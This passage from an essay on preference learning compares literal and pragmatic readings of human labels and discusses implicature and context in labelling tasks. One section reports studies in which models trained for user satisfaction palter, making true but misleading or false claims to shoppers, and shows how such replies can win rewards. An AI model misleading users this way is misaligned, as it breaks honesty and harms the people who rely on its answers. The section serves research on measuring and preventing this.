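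An experiment in the appendix to Jeon and colleagues' paper gives one reason to read labels literally. A simulated person could either correct a robot or switch it off, and the choice itself was informative. For instance, a sensible person would switch the robot off if every possible correction led through lava. A robot that took the choice into account learned more than one that did not, provided that the person had weighed the two kinds of feedback. When the person picked between them at random, the robot that assumed a reasoned choice ended up with badly wrong beliefs. If the person reasoned even moderately well, misjudging how well they reasoned did little harm. An empty comment box raises the same problem, because the annotator may have thought the label was enough or may have been in a hurry.

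### A ranking of four pairs

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved a general result about these mistakes. They define two humans and two robots, each in terms of the one before:

- The literal human, $H_0$, tries to do the task well, with some noise.
- The literal robot, $R_0$, infers the goal on the assumption that the human is literal.
- The pedagogic human, $H_1$, acts so as to inform the literal robot.
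- The pedagogic robot, $R_1$, infers the goal on the assumption that the human is pedagogic. Fisac and colleagues call such a robot pragmatic, which is the clearer word, since this robot interprets and does not teach.

The human and the robot share a payoff, $U(H, R)$. It can be the reward the robot goes on to earn or the accuracy of its inference. In any game of this kind,

$$U(H_1,R_1) \overset{(1)}{\ge} U(H_1,R_0) \overset{(2)}{\ge} U(H_0,R_0) \overset{(3)}{\ge} U(H_0,R_1).$$

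The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. $R_1$ is by definition the best response to $H_1$, so $R_0$ cannot do better with that human.
2. $H_1$ is by definition at least as good a partner for $R_0$ as $H_0$ is, so $R_0$ does at least as well with $H_1$.
3. $R_0$ is by definition the best response to $H_0$, so $R_1$ cannot do better with that human.

A literal robot with a human who is teaching never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a human who is not, if the teacher improves on the literal human and each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of human it assumes. The teacher may otherwise be irrational in any way.

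### Keeping off the grass

Milli and Dragan illustrate the two mistakes with a robot that watches a person walk and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is forbidden, everyone keeps to the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal human takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

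Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person keep to the pavement. The literal robot calculates

$$P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

For the pragmatic robot, the chance of seeing the person take the pavement when the grass is allowed is 0 instead of ½, so the probability that the grass is forbidden is 1. This is a quantity inference from an action, because the person could have shown that the grass was allowed but did not.

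If the person was teaching, the pragmatic robot is right and the literal robot is less confident than it could be. If the person was only walking, there is a one in three chance that the grass is allowed, but the pragmatic robot has ruled out that possibility.

More observations help the literal robot but may not help the pragmatic one. After a literal human walks on the pavement five times, the literal robot's confidence that the grass is forbidden is 32/33, or 97%. Now suppose both robots allow for a 5% chance that a person takes the wrong route by mistake, and a literal human is walking where the grass is allowed. The human takes each route half the time. The pragmatic robot counts each walk on the pavement as 19 to 1 evidence that the grass is forbidden and each walk on the grass as 19 to 1 evidence that it is allowed, so its belief swings back and forth and never settles. The literal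 robot counts a walk on the grass as 10 to 1 evidence that it is allowed and a walk on the pavement as less than 2 to 1 evidence that it is forbidden, so it soon gets the right answer.

### The test on people who were teaching

Milli and Dragan took their human data from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). The researchers recruited 60 people online and dropped two because of missing data. Each participant crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which one applied. One group only had to earn points. The other group also learned that someone else would watch their path and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the participant's bonus.

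To be informative, people in the second group walked over several kinds of safe tile and looped between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the first group. Ho and colleagues found that a standard literal learning algorithm recovered the rewards better from these paths than from the efficient ones. This supports the second step of the ranking, that teaching helps even a learner that treats the paths as ordinary demonstrations.

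Milli and Dragan gave the paths to both robots and counted how often each robot's best guess was the true reward function. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot with people who were only earning points did worst of the four pairings, and significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching, but that difference was not significant, so the safe conclusion is that the literal robot did no worse with either group.

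This contradicts the first inequality, so the pragmatic robot was not the best response to real teachers. It did beat the literal robot when simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly. One explanation is that some people don't teach when asked to. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only earning points, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot's accuracy was also 90% when each simulated person mixed the two ways of acting, in proportions estimated from the real participants.

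A fall of ten points is too small to explain the result, because the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and these hurt the pragmatic robot more.

The experiment used only one simple task, and participants taught with paths rather than labels. But its conditions favored the pragmatic robot in ways that annotation rarely does. Participants knew exactly which rewards they were teaching and that somebody would learn from them, and they earned money if that person did well. The researchers also took the pedagogic model's settings from earlier work that had fitted the model to how people teach. If pragmatic reading didn't help there, a developer needs a good reason to expect it to help with annotators who may not be teaching.

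### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, one that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. The mixed model predicted the teachers' paths far better than either pure model, but the robot that used it inferred their goals no better.

They explain why with a small example. People have one of two goals and give one of three signals. Only people with the first goal give the first signal, only people with the second goal give the third, and both groups give the middle one. In nine observations, people with the first goal gave the first signal twice and the middle signal once, and people with the second goal gave the middle signal twice and the third signal four times.

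Model 1 has the frequencies exactly right, while Model 2 swaps those of the middle and third signals for the second goal. Model 1 therefore assigns the nine signals four times the probability that Model 2 does. But predicting how often the third signal occurs doesn't help a learner infer people's goals, because that signal identifies the goal under either model. Only the middle signal is ambiguous. With even prior odds, Model 1 gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after that signal, while Model 2 gives the second goal 2/3, which happens to match the data. Model 2 therefore assigns the nine true goals a higher probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125 for Model 1.

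The example depends on the learner starting with even odds when six of the nine observations come from the second goal. With starting odds of two to one, Model 1 would do better, 0.148 to 0.128. Predicting well does no harm to a learner with the right model and the right starting odds. But every real model of annotators is wrong somewhere, and a developer who tests one by how well it predicts labels may improve parts that do not matter.

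Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They do prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, but only by having the person deviate at exactly the actions the learner observed. If choices vary smoothly enough with people's goals, they prove that

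$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred reward, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the assumed behaviour is from the real behaviour, and $c$ is larger when the choices distinguish goals more sharply. A better model of behaviour lowers this limit on the error, but it can still produce a larger error than a cruder model in a particular case, as long as both errors stay under their limits.

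### When the literal model is wrong too

The third step of the ranking assumes that the literal robot correctly interprets people who are not teaching. A Bradley–Terry learner does so only if annotators' mistakes are random. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and had a learner treat their errors as random. In some cases the learner did worse than if it had kept its prior. A learner told roughly which bias people had did better than the one that assumed random errors. If annotators favour longer answers whether or not the length helps, a literal learner will make the same kind of mistake. This is a reason to model annotators' biases, but modelling annotators as teachers would not correct the mistake.

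Another set of simulations seems to contradict the third step. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained robots to stack blocks from 100 demonstrations per goal. They scored each learner by multiplying how often it recognised the goal by how often it could reach one. With a teacher that was not trying to be informative, their literal learner scored 0.15 and their pragmatic learner 0.52. But their pragmatic learner has no theory of the teacher. It earns an extra reward for making its own goals recognisable through its actions, which also makes it better at recognising the teacher's goals. Their literal learner interprets demonstrations by comparing them with what it would have done itself, and it does this while still half-trained, so it is far from a best response to the teacher. With 1,000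 demonstrations per goal, the literal learner scored 0.70 and the pragmatic learner 0.73.

### How many teachers it takes

The ranking also leaves open which reading does better on average when some people teach and others do not. Let $g$ be what pragmatic reading gains with teachers, $U(H_1,R_1) - U(H_1,R_0)$, and let $l$ be what it loses with everyone else, $U(H_0,R_0) - U(H_0,R_1)$. If a share $p$ of people teach, pragmatic reading pays when $pg > (1-p)l$, which is to say when

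$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

The theorem guarantees that neither $g$ nor $l$ is negative, but it doesn't establish which is larger. Milli and Dragan's conclusion that one mistake is worse than the other compares a literal robot that has a teacher with a pragmatic robot that has none, so part of the difference comes from the teacher's help. A developer can choose the robot but mostly can't change how people behave.

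The grass shows how much the threshold can move. Suppose the robot earns 1 for taking a short cut across permitted grass, loses $c$ for crossing forbidden grass, and earns nothing if it stays off. After seeing someone keep to the pavement, the literal robot still thinks there is a one in three chance that the grass is allowed, so it crosses if $c$ is less than ½. The pragmatic robot stays off. Their average earnings are:

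| Cost of crossing forbidden grass | Robot | With non-teachers | With teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Literal | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | Pragmatic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | Literal | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | Pragmatic | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The ranking holds at both costs, but the share of people who must teach before pragmatic reading does better on average changes. At a cost of 0.1, more than 80% must teach, and at 0.4 the threshold falls to 20%. A developer who knows nothing about the people and wants to limit the worst outcome should still read literally, because the literal robot's worse result is never below the pragmatic robot's. At a cost of 0.4, that means giving up a possible gain of 0.20 to avoid a possible loss of 0.05.

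A learner could try to find out whether someone is teaching before reading extra meaning into their choices. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), a simulated learner watches a tutor pick coloured balls, and reads meaning into the choices only after five demonstrations in a row that would be unusual for someone who was not teaching. Comparison labels provide less evidence about the person giving them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

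When a labeler can only pick one of two answers, the choice of reading hardly matters, because the choices of a labeler who is trying to teach also follow the Bradley–Terry model, but with a different slope. A learner that gets the slope wrong misjudges the size of the differences between scores but still ranks the answers in the same order. The two readings differ on comments, ties, degrees of preference and unmentioned features. The feature swaps of Peng and colleagues can put a false label on half the training pairs, which shows how large $l$ can get.

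### The ceiling on literal inference

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that caution has a price of its own. Suppose a person does something that would be a perfectly good move under either of two goals. Their actual goal allows $k$ equally good moves and the rival goal allows $m$, with $m$ at least as large as $k$. If the robot's initial confidence in the actual goal is $b$, then however rational the person is, a literal robot's confidence after seeing the move can rise no higher than

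$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}.$$

If there is one good move under the actual goal and two under the rival, and both goals are equally likely beforehand, this probability is 2/3. The grass example gives the same result because the pavement is the only route if the grass is forbidden and one of two if it is allowed.

In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure that already has two. One target shape needs two more blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A person who wants the first shape puts a block at the side. If the robot's initial confidence in that shape was below 1/3, its confidence is still below 1/2 after this move, so it puts the next block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person could not have prevented this, because starting with a block on top would also have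 ruled out the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible.

A pragmatic robot expects anyone who wants the second shape to start with the block on top, since this takes no extra effort and avoids confusion. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the first shape, whatever it believed beforehand. In answer to Milli and Dragan, the paper argues that even if the robot's model of people is inaccurate, a pragmatic robot responds more to what they do and so gives them more control over the result.

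The argument shows that $g$ can be large, but it doesn't eliminate $l$. In the example, each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. Suppose one person in five wants the first shape, and the robot knows this. With people who take no account of the robot, the literal robot's team averages 1.6 points and the pragmatic robot's team 1.2, because half of those who want the second shape happen to start at the side. With people who teach, the literal robot's team still averages 1.6, but the pragmatic robot's team averages 2. Pragmatic reading therefore scores higher on average if more than half of people teach. The proofs also assume that the person chooses almost perfectly, and that the robot's uncertainty can be resolved in a single step of a live task.

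### Labels collected once

Steering is useful when people can see its effects. Someone building with a robot sees it place the wrong block, and can learn that the robot treats starting at the side as a signal. Annotators usually get no such feedback. In the ordinary procedure that *How Humans Help LLMs* describes, training starts only after the labels are collected, so an annotator never sees what the reward model learned from a label and cannot correct it.

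Mirenzi and Admoni point out that research on teaching machines generally assumes that the teacher knows the learner's state. Work that drops this assumption lets the teacher watch the learner's progress or ask it questions. An annotator who can do neither can't tell which label would be most informative. The code that emerges in the block game also depends on both players knowing the possible goals and the robot's initial beliefs. If only the learner knows the code, it will read meanings into the labels that the annotator didn't intend.

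Collecting labels in rounds, as Reflection AI does, helps a little because annotators might notice the answers changing, but none of them could trace a change to their own labels. The company also discards the ratings that differ most from the others, so it would probably discard an unusual label that someone picked to make a point.

The ceiling matters less for a large dataset, because it limits what a literal learner can conclude from one choice. Five walks on the pavement took the literal robot from 50% to 97%, and reward models train on thousands of comparisons. But no amount of data can distinguish two goals that lead to the same choice in every pair. If the longer answer is always the more accurate one, a literal learner can't tell which quality the annotators wanted. A comment from an annotator might settle it. Pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate would also settle it,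 and a learner could read those labels literally.

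## The case for reading implicature in the answers, not in the labels

The questions and answers that people label are full of implicature, no matter how a learner treats the labels. On the third of the four views, the learner should infer what this text implies and take the labels at face value. To predict people's choices and score unlabelled answers, a reward model must account for indirect requests in prompts and unstated suggestions in answers.

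Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and asks, "Is it normal for these to run to three pages?" "No, one page is usual" completely answers the literal question. But most people would also hear a request for help cutting the letter, and would prefer an answer that offers a shorter version too.

Suppose a shopper asks a shop's chatbot whether its cheapest phone supports 5G. The phone doesn't, but the chatbot replies, "This phone loads pages quickly on today's networks, and thousands of our customers use it to stream films." Everything in the reply is true, but it would be irrelevant if the phone lacked 5G, and a cooperative speaker who knew that would have said so. The shopper therefore concludes that the phone has 5G. A reward model that only checked each statement against the facts would not detect this false implication.

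Grice's assumption that speakers cooperate is safer for the shopper's question than for a label, because people who ask for something usually want the listener to work out what they mean. The assumption is less safe for the reply. A language model trained to earn high scores is not necessarily trained to inform, but readers tend to assume that its replies are meant to inform them, so true statements can mislead them.

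Developers ask models to do more than comply with the wording of a request. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduces the October 2026 version of its public guidance on model behaviour, OpenAI writes that its models increasingly need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions "only literally", or that aims for immediate approval, is least useful in cases its users did not foresee. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its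 own. A reward model that gave full marks to "No, one page is usual" would encourage the first failure, and one that read too much into every question would encourage the second.

### Judging answers by the maxims

Giving a judge Grice's maxims as a checklist is one way to make it attend to such things. In 2024, Miehling and colleagues adapted the maxims for AI assistants, splitting the original four into smaller ones, with one for each half of quantity. They also added benevolence, which concerns moral responsibility, and transparency, which concerns recognising one's own limits.

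Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025), in *AMULET*, used twelve of these smaller maxims to predict which answer people would prefer. They gave the language model GPT-4o a conversation with two possible final answers. GPT-4o decided which answer met each maxim better, and then used that analysis to choose between them. The conversations all had at least four human turns and came from the training and test parts of Anthropic's helpfulness data and from two other collections, WildFeedback and Nectar. In all four datasets, the preferred answer usually met more maxims:

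| Dataset | Preferred answer met more | Rejected answer met more | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, test | 75.0% | 19.6% | 5.4% |
| Anthropic, training | 75.4% | 18.6% | 6.0% |
| Nectar | 80.6% | 6.2% | 13.2% |
| WildFeedback | 81.6% | 9.0% | 9.2% |

This fits the idea that people reward cooperative answers, but GPT-4o judged how well the answers followed the maxims. A general bias towards one answer may have led it to rate that answer clearer, more relevant and more honest. Ramnath and colleagues checked some of its verdicts and judged 96% of them correct, which makes gross errors unlikely but doesn't rule out such a bias. They also presume that language models helped to generate and rank the answers in these datasets, so some of the agreement may be between one language model and another.

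The maxims were much less useful for choosing the preferred answer. When GPT-4o relied on them alone, it picked the preferred answer in 49.8% of the Anthropic test pairs, compared with 55.7% when the researchers simply asked it which answer was better. On WildFeedback, the figures were 62.2% and 75.1%. These scores look low because GPT-4o saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The result also depended on the judge. On the Anthropic test pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well with the maxims as without them, while a Qwen model did worse with them.

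Accuracy rose when Ramnath and colleagues added dialogue acts, descriptions of what a speaker is doing in each turn, such as asking, thanking or correcting. In the combined method, GPT-4o first chose using dialogue acts, and used the maxims only if its two choices disagreed. It scored 62.6% on the Anthropic test pairs, 6.9 points more than the plain judge. The gains were 5.9 points on the Anthropic training pairs, 3.3 on Nectar and 1.8 on WildFeedback.

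Little of the largest gain came from the maxims. On the Anthropic test pairs, dialogue acts alone scored 59.8% and left 15.9% of pairs tied. The maxims broke ties in 6.8% of all pairs, 2.8% correctly and 4.0% incorrectly, which is slightly worse than chance. They did better on WildFeedback and Nectar, where they broke about two ties correctly for every one they broke incorrectly.

Ramnath and colleagues also tested three leading reward models, none of which had been trained on these datasets. Without any checklist, the reward models scored between 63.3% and 68.7% on the Anthropic test pairs, more than GPT-4o did with dialogue acts and maxims together. On Nectar they scored between 72.1% and 77.7%, less than GPT-4o's 79.1%. The comparison favours the reward models, because they score one answer at a time and so would get half the pairs right by guessing. It also measures only how well they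 predict preferences, so a reward model could do well by giving higher scores to accurate and detailed answers, even if its scores didn't depend on what the answers implied.

A checklist would work poorly on the reply about the phone. The reply is true, clear, brief and polite, and its main fault is that it leaves out the one fact the shopper asked for. If a judge gave every maxim equal weight, the reply's strengths could easily outweigh that fault. The judge also couldn't detect the omission without the information that the phone has no 5G.

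### Misleading with true statements

Paltering means misleading people by telling them selected truths. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models paltered before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to earn good ratings.

Liang and colleagues ran their main experiment in a simulated shop with 1,200 scenarios. A shopper chose among three products but could see only their prices, and had to ask an AI assistant about everything else. Each scenario had three versions, in which the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't mention the feature. They compared two small Llama models with versions of the same models trained for immediate user satisfaction.

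Training made the models much more likely to make false claims. When the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b generated the claim that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the assistant had no information, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

The trained model still had much the same beliefs about the products, but its claims depended less on them. Liang and colleagues measured this with an index,

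$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement when it answers a multiple-choice question about it, $y$ is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells them it is false, and $r$ is the correlation between the two. A model that always reports what it believes has an index near 0. So does a consistent liar, because its claims also depend on its beliefs. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs has an index near 1. Training raised the index by 0.285.

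Another language model, o3-mini, then checked the answers for four kinds of misleading language. Paltering increased the most, by 57.8%, followed by unverified claims (55.6%), empty rhetoric (39.8%) and vague qualifiers (26.8%). The share of answers that received the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. The changes were smaller outside the shop, where paltering increased by 7.9% across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant and by 4.1% on political questions.

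Paltering also became more harmful to shoppers. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each of four kinds of language lowered the value people got from their final choice, holding the other three constant. The loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after, while the loss from unverified claims changed little (0.58 to 0.53). After training, paltering therefore did the most harm, even though paltering answers could pass a sentence-by-sentence fact check.

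The models were small, and the experiment put pleasing the shopper in direct conflict with telling the truth. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often current assistants palter, but better evidence that rewarding satisfaction can encourage it.

### How a false implicature earns a reward

The same thing can happen with comparison labels, even if every annotator is honest. Suppose annotators compare the chatbot's reply about the phone with a plain one, "No, this phone does not support 5G." Those who accept the false implicature think that the shopper has found what they wanted, and choose the misleading reply 90% of the time. Those who look up the specification choose the plain reply 90% of the time. If 30% of annotators look it up, the misleading reply wins

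$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fits this by scoring the misleading reply higher by $\ln(0.66/0.34)$, or about 0.66, and the language model then trains to produce more replies like it. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate more precise. Reading them as messages would not help either, since the annotators who accepted the implicature would have picked the same reply to teach a learner. The plain reply comes out ahead only if more than half of annotators check.

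A reward model that can detect implicature could do more harm than one that can't. A crude model might miss what the reply suggests, and so have no consistent basis for favouring it. A more capable one can detect that the reply will leave the shopper believing the phone has a feature it lacks, and will learn from the labels that people like such replies. Reasoning in the language model is not a reliable safeguard either. When Liang and colleagues had models reason before answering, paltering generally increased, by 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

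Understanding implicature helps a reward model if enough of the labels come from people who know the facts. Suppose annotators check the product specification in two-thirds of comparisons, where the misleading reply wins 10% of the time, and never check it in the rest, where the misleading reply wins 90% of the time. The misleading reply then wins 37% of comparisons overall, so a reward model with a single weight for "suggests something false" would learn to penalise misleading replies everywhere, including on products that nobody checked. But a model that could distinguish the two groups of products would fit the labels better by penalising false suggestions about the first group and rewarding them about the second. A large reward model may well be able to do this if, for example, annotators tend to check phones but not investment funds.

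Asking annotators to watch for paltering may not be enough. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify the four kinds of misleading language, their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed. People can evidently recognise the clearest examples, but an annotator who is not looking for them and does not have the specification will miss many others.

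### How well models understand implicature

Reward models usually start out as language models, so tests of language models give some idea of what a reward model could learn to detect. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested language models on a party game in which one player gives a clue to a number on a scale. For example, "early winter" might be a clue to 75 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100). The paper compared the models' guesses with those of 40 people for each of 100 clues. The largest models were nearly as accurate as people, and the guesses of the best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses.

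Adding the rational speech act model, which made the guesser reason explicitly about why the speaker had chosen a clue, did not significantly improve accuracy, though it did help models give better clues. The guessing result is encouraging for the third view because it suggests that a large model can understand what people mean without a developer building in a theory of the speaker. But people's guesses varied more than the models' did, so a reward model based on one of these models might be too sure of a single interpretation.

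Models did less well on questions whose meaning depends on the social situation. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) kept each question's wording the same but changed who asked it and why. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father asks his daughter while she is playing a game, but an admission when a panicked student asks her classmates. On 400 difficult cases, each with five possible meanings, the twelve models tested chose the meaning people agreed on 45% to 67% of the time, while people averaged 88%. Arai and Ren selected these cases partly because models and people disagreed about them, so the gap is larger than it would be on ordinary questions. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

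The kind of mistake models make is more informative than their scores. They often read too much into a question. In one case, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with groceries and confidently asks whether they need help carrying some. People understood this as an offer, but the model interpreted it as an insult about the younger sibling's strength. In another, a parent who had earlier ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the volume to be turned down, and the model interpreted this as an apology. A reward model with the same tendency would give harmless answers lower scores for things they did not imply. It would also favour answers that respond to wishes the user never had, which is the second of the failures OpenAI warns about.

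*Gricean Maxims in LLM Development* reports that newer models are worse than GPT-3.5 at switching from pragmatic to literal interpretation. When the task changed from interpreting sentences pragmatically to interpreting them literally, the rate of "false" answers fell by about 7 points for people and about 3 for GPT-3.5, but did not fall for GPT-4.1. This is weak evidence, since the differences are small and the summary is inconsistent about how well GPT-4o did in a second experiment.

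Models also have trouble when they must supply the information themselves. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) has models build Lego structures together. Three "directors" each see one side of the target and instruct a builder who sees none of it. The paper proves that, under its definitions, the builder can fully act only on instructions that satisfy all four of Grice's maxims. It predicts that false or irrelevant instructions will lead to failed moves, and incomplete, padded or unclear ones to legal moves that put the wrong block in the wrong place.

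In a preliminary test, every model could see all sides of the target. A GPT-4.1-mini builder working alone completed a further 62% of the structure on average, but a builder that had to rely on directors' instructions completed only a further 10% in 20 turns. The lone builder also had a tool that suggested moves towards the target, so poor communication does not explain the whole difference. Still, an instruction can look reasonable and send the builder the wrong way. To score such instructions properly, a reward model would have to predict what the builder would do with them.

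### Training on implied meaning

Developers can also train models directly to understand implicature. Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understand the Implication*, using about 66,000 indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. For example, answering "Can you make a cake?" with "Can birds fly?" means yes. The researchers paired each correct interpretation with a wrong one and gave reasons for both. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reasons for the correct interpretations. A linguist wrote 50 templates for the reasons behind the wrong ones, based on how people misunderstand a speaker who deliberately breaks a maxim. A listener might, for instance, take the reply about birds to be irrelevant.

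Sravanthi and colleagues found that models with one to two billion parameters became 11.12 percentage points more accurate when trained on reasons as well as yes-or-no verdicts. One method trained the models to imitate the correct interpretation and its reasons. The other trained them on pairs of interpretations, using the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate reward model. With reasons included, imitation usually worked better, and adding reasons to the pairs slightly lowered accuracy for one of the three models. Models may therefore learn more from seeing how someone reached the right interpretation than from knowing which of two is better.

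Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, used no human labels. Their models wrote their own practice questions and answered them by asking what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. This is the comparison with unused alternatives on which Grice's account of quantity rests. The models then trained to reason in this way without a prompt, and finally trained by reinforcement learning on a reward for correct interpretations. Qwen3-14B ended up about as accurate as people on all three tests for which human scores were available:

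| Test | Before training | Trained without comparing alternatives | Full method | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega (varied implied meanings) | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Ludwig (indirect yes-or-no answers) | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| MetoQA (expressions that stand for something else) | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

On PragMega, errors in which a model missed the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, and overly literal interpretations fell from 30 to 15. But inferences that the context did not support were no less common. Comparing alternatives taught the models to find implied meanings, but they still inferred more than the context supported, as did the models tested by Arai and Ren.

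The reward in this training came from a language model that compared each answer with a reference answer. This judge agreed with people on 80 of the 100 examples that Park and colleagues checked. It was accurate enough for the models to improve on outside tests, but its task was easier than that of a reward model for general conversation, which has no reference answer to show what the speaker meant.

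The phone example allows a more direct test. A developer could give a reward model the phone's specification along with the question, and score both the evasive reply and a plain "No". The developer would then change one line of the specification so that the phone has 5G, which makes the evasive reply's suggestion true and the plain "No" false, and score both replies again. A reward model that detected the implicature and took its truth into account would score the plain "No" higher in the first case and the evasive reply higher in the second. If it scored the evasive reply higher both times, it would be rewarding a good impression of the phone whether or not that impression was accurate.

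## The case for redesigning the labelling task

An annotator with the phone's specification on the screen would not be fooled by the evasive reply about 5G. The fourth view generalises this remedy. If labels depend on unstated facts, purposes and standards, developers should state them instead of training a reward model to guess them. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an early paper on learning from comparisons, whose researchers found it hard to label consistently themselves and thought it "better to design less ambiguous labeling tasks".

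Developers can redesign the labelling task in two opposing ways. They can state the asker's purpose or define what each button means, so that a label needs little interpretation. Or they can give both sides more to interpret by making labelling more like a conversation, in which the learner asks about particular things and shows what it has understood so far.

### One score for two kinds of asker

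Suppose travellers and programmers ask the question about the French capital equally often. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the longer answer is 1 point better than "Paris." for a traveller and 2 points worse for a programmer. Annotators see the question but not who asked it. Half imagine a traveller and choose the longer answer 73% of the time, and the other half imagine a programmer and choose it 12% of the time. The longer answer therefore wins 42.5% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.30 below the short answer for both groups.

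That score is wrong for both groups, and for travellers it ranks the wrong answer higher. Neither more labels nor a better grasp of implicature would correct it, because travellers and programmers type the same words. If the labelling screen showed who was asking and the reward model had the same information, the model could learn a separate score for each group.

Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgement is "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all circumstances, and "non-basic" if more information could reverse it. They think many comparison labels, perhaps most, are non-basic, and cite studies in which annotators agreed only about 65% of the time.

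### Adding context to the question

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested a way to supply the missing information. They had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets used to evaluate language models. It classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, with some queries in more than one class. Even a closed question, such as their example "What is the capital of France?", can leave an annotator guessing how long the answer should be.

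Three language models all classified 1,881 of the queries as needing more context. The models wrote follow-up questions and possible answers, about nine for each query. For "Is coffee good for you?", one follow-up question was "Do you have hypertension?", paired with the answer "yes". When 251 people checked a sample, they judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important.

People then compared answers from three pairs of language models, with three judges for each of 100 queries per pair. In one setting nobody saw the added context. In another only the judges saw it, and in the third the models also saw it before they answered. The table gives the percentage of queries each model won by majority vote, and the rest were ties:

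| Models compared | No context | Judges saw context | Judges and models saw context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o v. Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v. Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B v. Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

The middle column matters most for reward models, because there the answers stayed the same and only the judges' information changed. Human judges still preferred the same model in all three pairs, though ties became more common in two. Their preferred model changed only when the models had also seen the context and written different answers. By contrast, language models acting as judges changed their overall winner in all three pairs when only the judges saw the context, although one pair had been almost even.

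Context also made judges agree slightly more. Without it, 66% to 71% of judges sided with the majority, roughly a two-to-one split every time. That share rose by 3 to 5 percentage points when the judges saw the context and by 3 to 9 when the models saw it too, but only the largest increase was statistically significant. Judges who saw the context also justified their choices by surface features, such as style and length, 5 to 7 percentage points less often.

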